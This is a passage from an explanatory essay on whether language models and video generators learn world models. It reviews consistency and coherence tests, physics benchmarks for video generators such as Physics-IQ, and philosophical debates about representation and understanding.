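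These scores are weak evidence about world models. A program that stored one answer to each question would get 100%, and a model that answers correctly by luck or from memory can repeat that answer every time. Consistency isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a class of errors in which a model gives the same wrong answer in 15 random samples and in its most likely response. Checking for disagreement between samples would miss all of these errors.

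Agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, show the same problem. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was correct on 86% of the tasks where it behaved consistently and 53% of those where it did not. Much of this difference arises because agents tend to be both consistent and correct on easy tasks. On hard tasks, the scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong across the models tested, and in about 70% of those 52 the agent had genuinely committed to a wrong answer.

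*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used a more demanding test of whether a model applies a concept in the same way across related prompts. Among models with similar benchmark scores, the more consistent ones were also more likely to repeat known mistakes. Within a single model, though, mistakes were no more likely on the concepts it applied most consistently. One possible explanation is that some models have more settled misconceptions. A coherent but inaccurate world model would also produce consistent mistakes, so consistency and accuracy need separate tests.

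Different questions about the same fact are more revealing because they are like two taxi routes to the same intersection. A model with one map should answer them consistently. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found such contradictions even on simple tasks. Some arose because a model made reasoning errors when it considered the same objects in a different order.

### Three people and three seats

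Vafa and colleagues had already applied their coherence tests to general language models in 2024, using puzzles about seating three people, A, B and C, in three seats. The model reads statements such as "A is in seat 2", and the state is the set of seatings that are still possible.

There are six possible seatings. "A is in seat 2" leaves two of them, with B and C at the ends in either order. "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two, because only the end seats are two apart, so both statements lead to the same state. After either one, B could be in seat 1 but not in seat 2. Compression precision here measures whether a model allows the same further statements in both cases.

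They also gave the models ordinary puzzles with enough statements to settle where everyone sits. These were the results:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
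| GPT-3.5 turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle but treated two equivalent sets of statements alike only about a fifth of the time. The larger Qwen model, which solved slightly fewer, was far more coherent. (The text of the paper says that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its own table gives this model 0.53.)

Vafa and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on some logic tasks without a coherent world model. The conclusion is sound for these models, but the two tests differ in difficulty as well as in what they measure. A finished puzzle has one answer, which a model can find by combining the statements at the end. In the harder coherence test, the model must work out what is still possible when the statements leave several seatings open. This difference may explain why Qin and colleagues, whose prompts always settled the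 answer, found such orderly representations of family trees.

The scoring is also as strict as it was for the taxi routes, since a pair fails if the answers disagree on even one statement. If the test covered ten statements per pair and disagreements were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean GPT-4's answers disagreed on about 14% of them. That is still a high rate for a puzzle with only six possible seatings.

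All eight models predate systems that reason at length before they answer. A newer model could write out the remaining seatings and check each statement against the list, which would probably make its answers more coherent. The record of the state would then be partly in text that anyone could read, not only in the model's activations.

### Critics and defenders

Some disagreements about language models arise because people apply different standards. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models cannot build and maintain "adequate, interpretable, dynamically updated models of the world". His main example is chess, including a scene in which a player moves an opponent's pawn sideways across several squares.

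An illegal move like this is good evidence that no accurate record of the board controlled the output at that moment. It is weaker evidence that the system has no record at all, since a partial record, or one the system didn't use, could lead to the same move. Marcus also requires more than the representational definition does. Llama-2's map is not interpretable in any ordinary sense, because reading it takes a trained probe. The most important of his three requirements is that a model be updated, which research on the internal mechanisms of language models has only recently begun to study.

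Yann LeCun requires a world model to be a simulator, so a map of cities inside Llama-2 would not qualify, however accurate it was. His position is therefore compatible with most of the evidence from probes. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 paper of his for the view that networks superficially mimic their training data. They also describe JEPA, his proposed design for autonomous agents, as one in which engineers decide where the world model is and how it learns.

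A language model that worked as a simulator would be more relevant to LeCun's view. *From Word to World* (2025) describes fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model to simulate text-based games by predicting what happens in them. In three structured games, action sequences that agents worked out in the simulator nearly always remained possible in the real game, with consistency ratios of 91% to 96%. The simulator tended to drift in more open-ended settings. It was also less reliable with weaker agents, whose behaviour was less like its training data, and the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was often below 70%. The taxi networks had similar trouble with detours. Because the researchers trained the model specifically to simulate these games, its success doesn't show that ordinary training on text produces a simulator.

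In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that earlier machine learning systems often relied on shortcuts instead of learning the concept their designers intended. One network that classified photos of skin lesions did well on pictures like those in its training data, but it was partly responding to something other than the lesion. Such failures are a reason to distrust high scores on familiar inputs, though they cannot establish what a particular language model has learned. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* presents the Othello studies as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models, and sets out evidence on both sides.

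Jacob Andreas, who studies language and AI at MIT, is among those who find evidence of partial world models. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), which he co-wrote, refers to a growing body of work suggesting that language models represent the state of the world even though they train only on the surface form of text. To study how they might do this, the paper uses a simple task in which a model reads a series of rearrangements of a fixed set of objects and predicts where each one ends up. Many other problems that involve tracking a state reduce to this task when there are at least five objects. But Andreas and his colleagues trained or fine-tuned the models for the task, so their results suggest a mechanism that ordinary language models might use but do not show that they use it.

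Andreas also took part in an earlier study, in 2021, in which researchers gave a language model English descriptions of a series of actions in a small, restricted domain and found internal representations of the resulting situation. Li and colleagues note that the readings were significantly better than chance but far from perfect, and that there was no evidence that the model used the same representations when it read other kinds of text. They treat this as an example of a local world model. The representations in Qin and colleagues' study of family trees are much more precise, but they too describe only the situation in the prompt.

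## Video generators: coherent scenes and the laws of physics

Companies and journalists have treated coherent video as direct evidence that a model simulates the world. In February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, which generated realistic videos from written descriptions, as "a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real world" (OpenAI, 2024). The evidence in the technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (OpenAI, 2024), was a set of sample videos up to a minute long. When the camera moved, people and scenery moved consistently through three-dimensional space. Animals often looked the same after something blocked them from view. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit a burger left a bite mark. OpenAI also acknowledged that glass did not shatter correctly, eating did not always change the food, and objects sometimes appeared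 from nowhere.

A 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Mint claims more generally that "generating a coherent video depends on simulating a coherent world". Its argument is that the output would be nonsensical if the laws of reality changed between frames.

### From coherent frames to a simulated world

This reasoning is right about the video itself. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, define a physically coherent video as one that fits some sequence of states. Let $z_t$ be the positions, velocities and other physical quantities at frame $t$, $F$ the law that governs how they change, $\delta$ the time between frames and $R$ a function that draws a state as an image. The frames $I_1, I_2, \dots$ are coherent if there are states for which

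$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t + \delta F(z_t) \quad \text{and} \quad I_t = R(z_t).$$

The definition requires only that such states exist, not that the generator contains them. A film of a bouncing ball satisfies the definition, even though the projector doesn't simulate a ball.

A video generator produces scenes that nobody has filmed, so it does more than replay footage. Its frames might be consistent with each other because the network tracks objects and the forces on them, or because it imitates how things looked and changed in its training videos.

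Sora's design makes the second possibility easy to imagine. The system compresses a video and cuts it into patches, each covering part of the image for a short time. During training, the network receives patches with random noise added and learns to predict the clean ones. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. It processes patches from the whole clip together, so it can make a dog in one frame match the dog in a much later frame without calculating how the dog moved in between.

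The text prompt is another possible source of coherence. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple, which a model might generate because it understands the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt specified it. The prompt may also contain more than the user wrote. OpenAI used GPT, its language model, to expand short requests into detailed captions for Sora, so some of the knowledge about what happens next may have come from GPT.

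Researchers sometimes make the same inference as journalists. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says video models have impressively learned physical principles from watching videos. Its example is Google's Veo 3, which can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that is consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, distinguish producing plausible sequences from having internal representations that track states and the transitions between them.

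The term "world model" adds to the confusion. *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* (Bariach, 2026) calls a system that generates explorable environments an interactive world model, regardless of what its network represents.

Coherent video is still some evidence of a world model, but a video of a basketball on a staircase is weak evidence because the scene is so familiar. Unfamiliar scenes should be a better test.

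### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on simulated scenes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In the simplest scenes, a ball moved sideways at constant speed. In others, two balls collided or a ball fell while moving sideways. The researchers varied the number of training videos from 30,000 to 3 million and the generators' size from about 22 million to 310 million parameters. Each generator received the first three frames of a 32-frame video, which are enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the rest. A program then measured the speeds in the generated frames.

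For constant motion, the largest of these networks had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range. This was nearly perfect, since the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on real simulator videos. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Neither more data nor a larger network reliably helped. A medium-sized network's errors were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then 3 million.

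The ball follows a very simple rule, moving the same distance in every frame. The networks predicted its motion accurately at familiar speeds but did not learn the rule in a form that covers other speeds.

The researchers also left gaps inside the training range. One network was trained only on speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled the training videos. With a narrower gap, the network usually got the missing speeds right. It also did well on collisions with combinations of speeds that were missing from the training data but surrounded by training examples.

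#### Copying the nearest case

Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks imitate the closest training example instead of applying general rules. In one experiment, they trained a network on videos of balls moving right at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0. When they showed it slower balls, it made them go faster. When they added mirror images of the training videos, in which balls moved left, the network sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, which no ball in the training videos did.

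A ball moving right at 2.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any ball moving left. So if the network copied the closest case, closeness must have depended on something other than velocity, perhaps on how the opening frames looked. A slow ball hardly moves over three frames, so those frames look similar whether it is moving left or right.

To find out which features matter most, the researchers trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a red square. It immediately turned the square into a ball. It also turned blue balls into squares, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests. In similar experiments with other pairs of features, the networks preserved colour most, then size, then velocity, and shape least. No object in the training videos changed shape, so a network that tracked objects should have kept the square's shape.

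These results are good evidence that the networks haven't learned a general law of motion, but they do more than copy training videos. They match new speeds within the training range almost exactly, which they couldn't do by retrieving the nearest video. They must extract something like the ball's speed from the opening frames and use it, at least within that range.

#### New combinations of familiar objects

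The networks did better when the novelty lay in how familiar things combined. Kang and colleagues used a two-dimensional simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They reserved 10 combinations for testing and trained on up to 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. People then judged whether the generated videos looked physically impossible:

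| Combinations in training | Familiar combinations judged impossible | New combinations judged impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

A smaller network trained on 60 combinations had a rate of 24% on new ones. Both size and variety therefore helped, as varied routes helped the taxi networks. The test is lenient, though, because a video can look possible and still show the wrong outcome. For example, a difference of one pixel may decide whether a ball fits through a gap, and the networks sometimes got this wrong in videos that looked plausible.

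A commercial generator learns from far more varied videos than these networks did, so fewer situations fall outside the range of its training data. Its output is more reliable as a result, but it is harder to tell whether the generator has learned a general rule or has seen similar examples.

### Real experiments on film

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests existing models on real events and sets out the main arguments on both sides. Supporters think a model can't predict the next frame without understanding how things move and fall. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can't experiment, so it can't easily tell causes from correlations. That argument goes too far if it rules out learning from observation altogether. Othello-GPT was trained only on game transcripts and still learned a representation of the board that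 affects its moves, although the random moves in those transcripts may have served as a kind of experiment.

The researchers' benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 physical events, such as dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the middle of the row. They filmed each event twice from three angles, in eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a description, and generates the next five seconds.

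One measure compares where movement occurs. If $A$ is the area that moves in the real video and $B$ the area that moves in the generated one, the score is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the overlap as a share of the combined area. Other measures also take account of when the movement occurs, how much there is and how far the pixels differ. The researchers scaled the total so that a second take of the same real event would score 100.

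The best of the models tested, all now superseded, scored 29.5. The original Sora came last with 10.0, even though its videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video, was shown pairs of one real and one generated video and asked to pick the generated one. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 74.8% of the time for the next most realistic model. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy.

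That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison covered only eight versions of six models, and a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.7 to count as significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to other camera angles, which isn't a mistake about physics. Some individual failures are more revealing. When someone lowered a burning match into water, one model added a candle, which the match then lit. Another, given a video of a red pool table, immediately turned it green. Most pool tables are green, so the model seems to have reproduced their usual color instead of the one in the video.

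#### Scores of newer models

In Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, the benchmark itself came under examination. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. The researchers corrected both problems and gave every video equal weight. They also rewrote the prompts to suit each model. Six newer models then scored as follows:

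| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

All six still score far below 100, but the scores depend on more than physics. Rewritten prompts helped Sora 2 mainly by keeping its camera still. With the original prompts, Sora 2's score fell from 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 to 15.7 in April 2026. Such a large drop probably means that the service changed in some way, and nothing suggests that the model became worse at modeling how objects fall.

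All six models also started from a single frame. A photograph of a rolling ball does not show how fast it is going, so even a perfect simulator could not reliably predict its motion unless the prompt gave the speed. In the original study, the two models with both single-frame and multi-frame versions scored higher with several frames than with one (29.5 against 20.3, and 23.0 against 19.0). The benchmark can also penalise a video that shows a different but physically possible outcome.

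A model with a low score may therefore still represent something about physics. The survey *World Models* concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects usually falling, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That seems fair, but a world model in the representational sense can be approximate and does not have to enforce those laws.

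### Veo 3 and untrained tasks

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) make a more optimistic argument in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, based on tasks that the video generator Veo 3 was not trained to do. They gave the model a starting image and a written instruction for each of 62 kinds of task, and judged 12 attempts at each. It could outline the objects in a picture, show things floating or burning, and remove objects from a pile in a sensible order. They conclude that Veo 3 can perceive, model and manipulate the visual world.

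Success on new tasks is better evidence of a world model than attractive videos are, just as transfer tests are more revealing than next-token tests. In the most relevant numerical test, models had to generate a video of a red circle sliding through a maze without crossing a wall at any point. The particular mazes are unlikely to have been in the training data. On 5-by-5 mazes, Veo 3 succeeded within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

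However, ten attempts is generous, because a system that solved each maze only one time in seven would do about as well. The researchers also counted any success in the 12 attempts as evidence of the ability. That may be reasonable for testing what the model can do, but a reliable world model should not need so many tries.

Wiedemer and colleagues did not measure performance on the physical tasks beyond these 12 attempts, because other benchmarks already cover that area. Veo's service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and that model probably supplied the answers to some tasks, such as sudoku. To check whether it could have solved the mazes too, they gave the images to a language model alone. It could not solve them reliably, so the video generator contributed something of its own to the maze solutions.

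The model's performance also varied with the task's wording and appearance. When it had to complete a symmetrical pattern, its scores on the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for shapes and 64 for random patterns. It separated objects from their background better when asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video production. The model may have useful representations of objects, but its ability to use them seems to depend on familiar cues.

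### Looking away and looking back

Interactive generators allow a more direct test, since a user can turn the camera away and back. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates an environment from a text description and generates each new view as the user moves through it. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the developers report 24 frames per second, several minutes of largely consistent interaction and a visual memory of about a minute. The first Genie model had a memory of only 16 frames (*From Masks to Worlds*, 2025). In January 2026 Google released Project Genie, an experimental tool for exploring such worlds. Mint reports that its simulations run for at most 60 seconds before they start to degrade.

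If the camera turns left and then right by the same amount, and nothing in the scene has moved, a coherent generator should show the original view again, but many don't. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) gives an example in which new trees appear after the camera turns away and back.

A generator can also look more consistent when little changes in its videos. *MemoBench* (2026) used 360 clips to test whether objects that left the view came back correctly. No model scored above 0.6 for their reappearance. Models without camera controls got inflated consistency scores because their videos were almost motionless, so little left the view.

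*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a camera can return to something it has already shown. In the easier kind, it returns to the same view. In the harder kind, it shows an object from one place, moves while the object is out of view, and then turns to show it from a new angle. A stored picture would be enough for the easier kind but not for the harder one, because the object's size and perspective must change, along with what it hides.

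Si and colleagues gave six open models the true video up to the moment of return, so that other errors would not obscure the results. This test used 600 cases from 33 computer-generated scenes. In 60 more cases, the same six models, along with Genie 3 and another commercial system, generated the whole journey. New viewpoints were generally harder than familiar ones. The models' strengths also differed considerably between the two tests, so a poor return after a long journey may result from drift or bad steering as well as poor memory.

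#### How systems keep a scene

Genie 3 is closed to outside inspection, so researchers can judge its memory only from its output. *From Masks to Worlds* contrasts systems that build an explicit three-dimensional scene with frame-by-frame generators such as the Genie series. These generators may rely on stored intermediate results from earlier frames. They are flexible but tend to lose context and invent objects over longer periods.

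Developers of other systems have described their methods. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) uses the camera's position to find relevant earlier views and feeds them back into the network. *GSExplorer* (2026) describes systems that store clouds of points in space, while its own design keeps a three-dimensional scene and updates it as the video continues. Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, goes further and creates the whole space before anyone explores it.

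These methods make a scene more stable without requiring the network to learn a world model. If a program stores the positions of the walls and supplies them whenever the camera returns, the network only has to render them. The combined system contains a representation of the scene, but the engineers built it in, so it would not count as learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard.

#### What happens out of sight

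Remembering how a room looked is also much easier than keeping track of events in it. Suppose a man is walking towards a door when the camera turns away. If it turns back five seconds later, he should be nearer the door or gone. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) cites WRBench, a test of 23 models on 9,600 videos. When an object came back into view, it typically resumed "in the state at which it was abandoned", so the man would still be where he was when the camera turned away.

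This is strong evidence that those systems do not simulate the unseen part of the scene, because a simulator in Craik's sense would have to update it. The freeze could still be compatible with a representation of what the camera saw. *Persistent Computational State* describes the failure as well established but its cause as unsettled, and notes that WRBench and another benchmark both attribute the failure to the models themselves.

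*WorldFoundry* (2026) recommends separate tests for memory of a scene's appearance and memory of changes caused by the user's actions. A generator might correctly restore an untouched room but show a vase intact after the user broke it.

### Looking inside, and predicting something other than pixels

The tests described so far all judge output. Kang and colleagues treated their networks' internal knowledge as inaccessible and tested how well the networks generalised instead, though they had trained the networks themselves and could have probed them. Outsiders can probe open models such as Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, though not Sora, Veo 3 or Genie 3.

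Finding a ball's speed with such a probe would show little about what the network had learned, because speed is easy to calculate from the ball's positions in the opening frames. A better target would be the ball's position after a collision behind a screen, which no simple function of those frames gives. If the probe found that position in the activations, a researcher could change it there and check whether the ball emerged in a different place. This would test for a hidden physical state, as flipping a disc tested for a board in Othello-GPT.

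LeCun doubts that generating realistic video is the right goal. In Mint's account of his argument, people plan without picturing every moment. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers the chance of rain, not the appearance of every street they will walk down. LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) is supposed to allow similar shortcuts. According to *A Survey* (2025), a version for video, V-JEPA, learns by predicting the missing parts of a video as abstract features, without having to fill in the pixels.

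Physics-IQ provides some support for this approach. When Motamed and colleagues filmed the same event twice, the areas of movement overlapped by only 68%, and by 54% when timing also counted. Even with an excellent understanding of physics, a model could not predict every detail of the second video from the first. A model that produces every pixel must use some of its capacity on such details, while a model that predicts features can in principle ignore them.

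Sora also works on compressed video, which makes the contrast between feature predictors and existing generators less sharp. But its compressed version must retain enough detail to reconstruct the picture. A generator can also produce plausible details without predicting the real ones, so unpredictable detail doesn't make good physics impossible. Predicting abstract features doesn't solve every problem with learning from video. If the frames don't show whether a ball is narrow enough to pass through a gap, a feature predictor trained on them lacks that information too.

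The most suggestive evidence for LeCun's approach comes from combining it with a video generator. Rädsch and colleagues report that the highest score on the original Physics-IQ benchmark was 62.6, compared with 35.4 for the best of their six models under the original rules. Jianhao Yuan and colleagues achieved the higher score by using a world model that predicts abstract features to guide a generator while it produced a video. If the guidance caused the improvement, the feature predictor must contain information that helps to separate better continuations from worse ones. But the generator still had to be able to produce the better continuations, so its usual output may understate what it has learned about physics.

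## Whether a patchwork of partial rules counts as a world model

Most of the networks in these experiments seem to fall between lookup tables and complete models. Othello-GPT has an internal board that researchers can read and edit, but it appears to compute this board with many local rules. The video generators that Kang and colleagues trained predict a ball's motion almost perfectly at speeds within their training range and badly at others. Some researchers would call such a patchwork a partial world model, and others would say it isn't a model at all. Who is right depends partly on what makes an internal pattern a representation, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

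### What it takes to represent a square

Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that theories of representation have converged on two main conditions. A pattern must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide its behaviour. They add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. A single square in Othello-GPT, such as E6, illustrates these requirements.

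Yetman measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $R$ is the internal pattern and $z$ is the state of E6, the information is

$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R),$$

where $H(z)$ is the entropy of the square's state and $H(z \mid R)$ is the entropy that remains once the pattern is known. Suppose that E6 is empty in 53% of positions and otherwise equally likely to be "mine" or "yours". Its entropy is then about 1.47 bits, where one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. If a probe reads the square correctly 99.6% of the time, at most 0.04 bits of uncertainty remain. The activations therefore carry at least 97% of the information about E6.

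Many things carry this kind of information, though, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something only required carrying information about it, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world.

The requirement of use is harder to meet. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets, but not the ink, because drivers use it to navigate and nobody acts on what it shows about the ink. The pattern for E6 probably carries incidental information too, such as roughly how many moves the players have made. But when researchers edit such a pattern, the network's predictions change to fit a board with a different disc on the corresponding square, so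 the network uses the pattern as information about the disc.

#### How a pattern can be wrong

It is harder to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog fires when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the cell represents whatever makes it fire, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution is to say that the cell's function is to detect flies, because detecting flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, so firing at a bee is a mistake. In a neural network, training can take the place of evolution. Training shaped the pattern for E6 because tracking the disc improved the predictions, so a reading of "mine" when the disc is "yours" is an error.

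The pattern's function isn't entirely clear, however. Training rewarded it only for helping to predict moves, and probes read squares less accurately when they don't affect the next move. Perhaps its function is to track E6 only when E6 matters to the rest of the game. The problem is larger for language models, because next-token training seems to select patterns for tracking text rather than the world. Millière and Buckner mention a proposal that later training on human preferences could solve this, because it favours factually accurate answers and so can give internal patterns the function of representing facts.

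They also describe how to test whether a wrong representation causes a mistake. Their example is a language model that gives a singular subject a plural verb. The researcher checks whether a probe reads the subject as plural, then edits the activations towards singular. If the model now chooses a singular verb, the wrong representation probably caused the mistake.

The same test would work for E6. A researcher would look for an illegal move that would have been legal if E6 were "mine" instead of "yours", check whether the probe reads "mine", and correct the pattern to see whether the illegal move disappears. The interventions on Othello-GPT instead turned correct readings into incorrect ones. They show that a wrong reading would lead to wrong moves, but not that wrong readings explain the network's own mistakes. In the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity attacked, many of the illegal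 moves were also illegal on the board the probe read, so wrong readings didn't explain them.

Yetman does not require that a representation be capable of error, and objects to the idea that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. If a map of Toronto showed only the highways correctly, a driver who used only the highways would do as well with it as with a perfect map. This is a good objection to a simple link between accuracy and success. But the requirement is only that a representation can be wrong, and this map meets it because it is wrong about most of the city.

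These conditions concern what information a pattern carries and what effect it has, not how the network computed it. A pattern produced by hundreds of local rules can therefore represent a square just as well as one produced by a single rule.

### Knowledge, tools and degrees of understanding

Representing individual squares might still not be enough for a world model, which should also capture how the parts of a situation fit together. Millière and Buckner define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of the system's environment and that the system needs in order to succeed. They think Othello-GPT meets this minimal definition.

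Philosophers care about world models partly because of the worry that language models are like Block's lookup machine. In the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner argue that evidence of world models would be critical to answering this worry. On the view they discuss, a system is intelligent only if it represents some of what people know about the world and produces its output by transforming those representations appropriately.

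As behavioural evidence, Millière and Buckner cite a study in which researchers showed GPT-4 the code of a text game and asked it to write another about a different everyday task. The new game ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when GPT-4 could use error messages to correct its code. Millière and Buckner call this very tentative evidence of a world model. Even that may overstate it, since a game can run without representing the task correctly.

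A patchwork of rules does more than lookup, because the rules produce answers to inputs that nobody stored. It's less clear that the rules provide the knowledge of the world that intelligence is supposed to require. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call the ability to give good answers to a wide range of prompts "instrumental knowledge". They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which requires using a model of the objects and causes that the answer is about. A translation program, for instance, might learn how phrases in two languages correspond without representing anything the phrases describe.

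In their main example, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts, which they consider correct. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten attempts. The physical problem is the same, so a model of the forces involved should give the same answer. They suggest that GPT-4 might instead compare how plausible the phrases are, which works less well for less common phrases. The example is old and involves only two prompts, but it illustrates how to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart.

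Yildirim and Paul think a language model can have a partial world model. Detailed models take a lot of computation, and most tasks don't need them. A rough simulation is enough to predict whether a spilled liquid will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a finer one. They therefore expect language models to acquire as much worldly knowledge as common training tasks reward, and to be less accurate on tasks that need more detail. On this account, training should usually produce a patchwork of partial rules.

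Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject the whole project, arguing that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and that "the map does not know the way home". They hold that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the tool. They also deny that prediction can amount to causal understanding. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red lights on a wall can predict that green will follow red without knowing that there is a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. In their view, people acquire the idea of a cause by acting in the world and by seeing others act.

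The comparison with a map supports Goddu and colleagues' claim about knowledge but doesn't count against world models. A map represents a city without knowing anything, and it can be accurate, partial or badly wrong. The argument about traffic lights is more relevant because it concerns what a predictor can learn. It works for the lights because a three-step cycle is enough to predict them. But Othello moves follow no such cycle, and training on them did produce a representation of the board, which corresponds to the cause of the lights in the analogy. The network's learning still doesn't amount to knowing what would happen if somebody changed the rules, and that knowledge is closer to what Goddu and colleagues mean by causal understanding.

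Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take a middle position. They distinguish three levels of understanding by the mechanism behind each:

- *Conceptual understanding* requires an internal feature that unifies the many ways in which the same thing can appear. One feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
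- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between such features that represent particular facts and keep up with changes.
- *Principled understanding* requires a compact mechanism that derives many facts from a common rule, so that the model no longer has to memorise them.

Beckmann and Queloz hold that the more sophisticated mechanisms coexist with heuristics and memorised text in a single model, so they ask which mechanisms perform a given task instead of how to classify language models as a whole. By these standards, Othello-GPT appears to have state-of-the-world understanding of its board but little principled understanding of Othello. That seems a better description than a simple yes or no, although "understanding" may be too strong a word for what the experiments found.

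### The demand for one compact rule

People who argue that a patchwork is not a world model usually assume that a model of Othello should contain something like the game's short, general rules. By that standard, a network with hundreds of separate rules for separate squares seems not to have learned the game itself.

Compactness is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the state. The program that plays cumulative Connect-4 by choosing columns at random follows one short rule and represents nothing about the board. Surveyors who each measured one district of a city by different methods could still assemble an accurate map, which would be a model of the city as long as the districts fitted together.

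How many rules a model uses is a separate question from whether they produce a coherent whole. Millière and Buckner ask whether a world model must be globally coherent, and they cite the "bag of heuristics" analysis as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT's is. But the version trained on random games did well on the coherence tests, so its many rules seem to produce a fairly coherent board. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths did badly, and their incoherence is evidence against their having a good map, whatever rules caused it.

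Compactness affects how far a model's abilities extend, because a general rule also covers cases absent from the training data. Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking, in which a network seems to only memorise its training data for a long time and then suddenly begins to generalise. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if a compact method had replaced the memorised examples. A compact mechanism is therefore a good sign that a network will handle new cases, even if a network can represent the state without one.

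Some heuristics also bypass the state. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might use a map, or she might live in a town where taking every right turn leads to the school. An observer who knew only that she arrived could not tell which method she used. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, often classified one sentence as implying another if the first contained all the words of the second. By this rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". The rule worked well on common test sets and failed on sets designed to expose it.

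Yetman concludes that no universal standard sets how reliable a heuristic must be to support a representation. Maha's right-turn rule, for example, is reliable in one town and useless in the next. The conclusion seems correct, but her rule also differs in kind from most of those in Othello-GPT. It links a junction directly to a turn, without representing where she is or where the school is. The local rules in Othello-GPT contribute to a representation of the board, which other parts of the network then use. A patchwork of rules like Maha's isn't a world model however well it performs, but a patchwork like Othello-GPT's can be one for the positions where its rules produce the right board.

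### Distorted maps in people's heads

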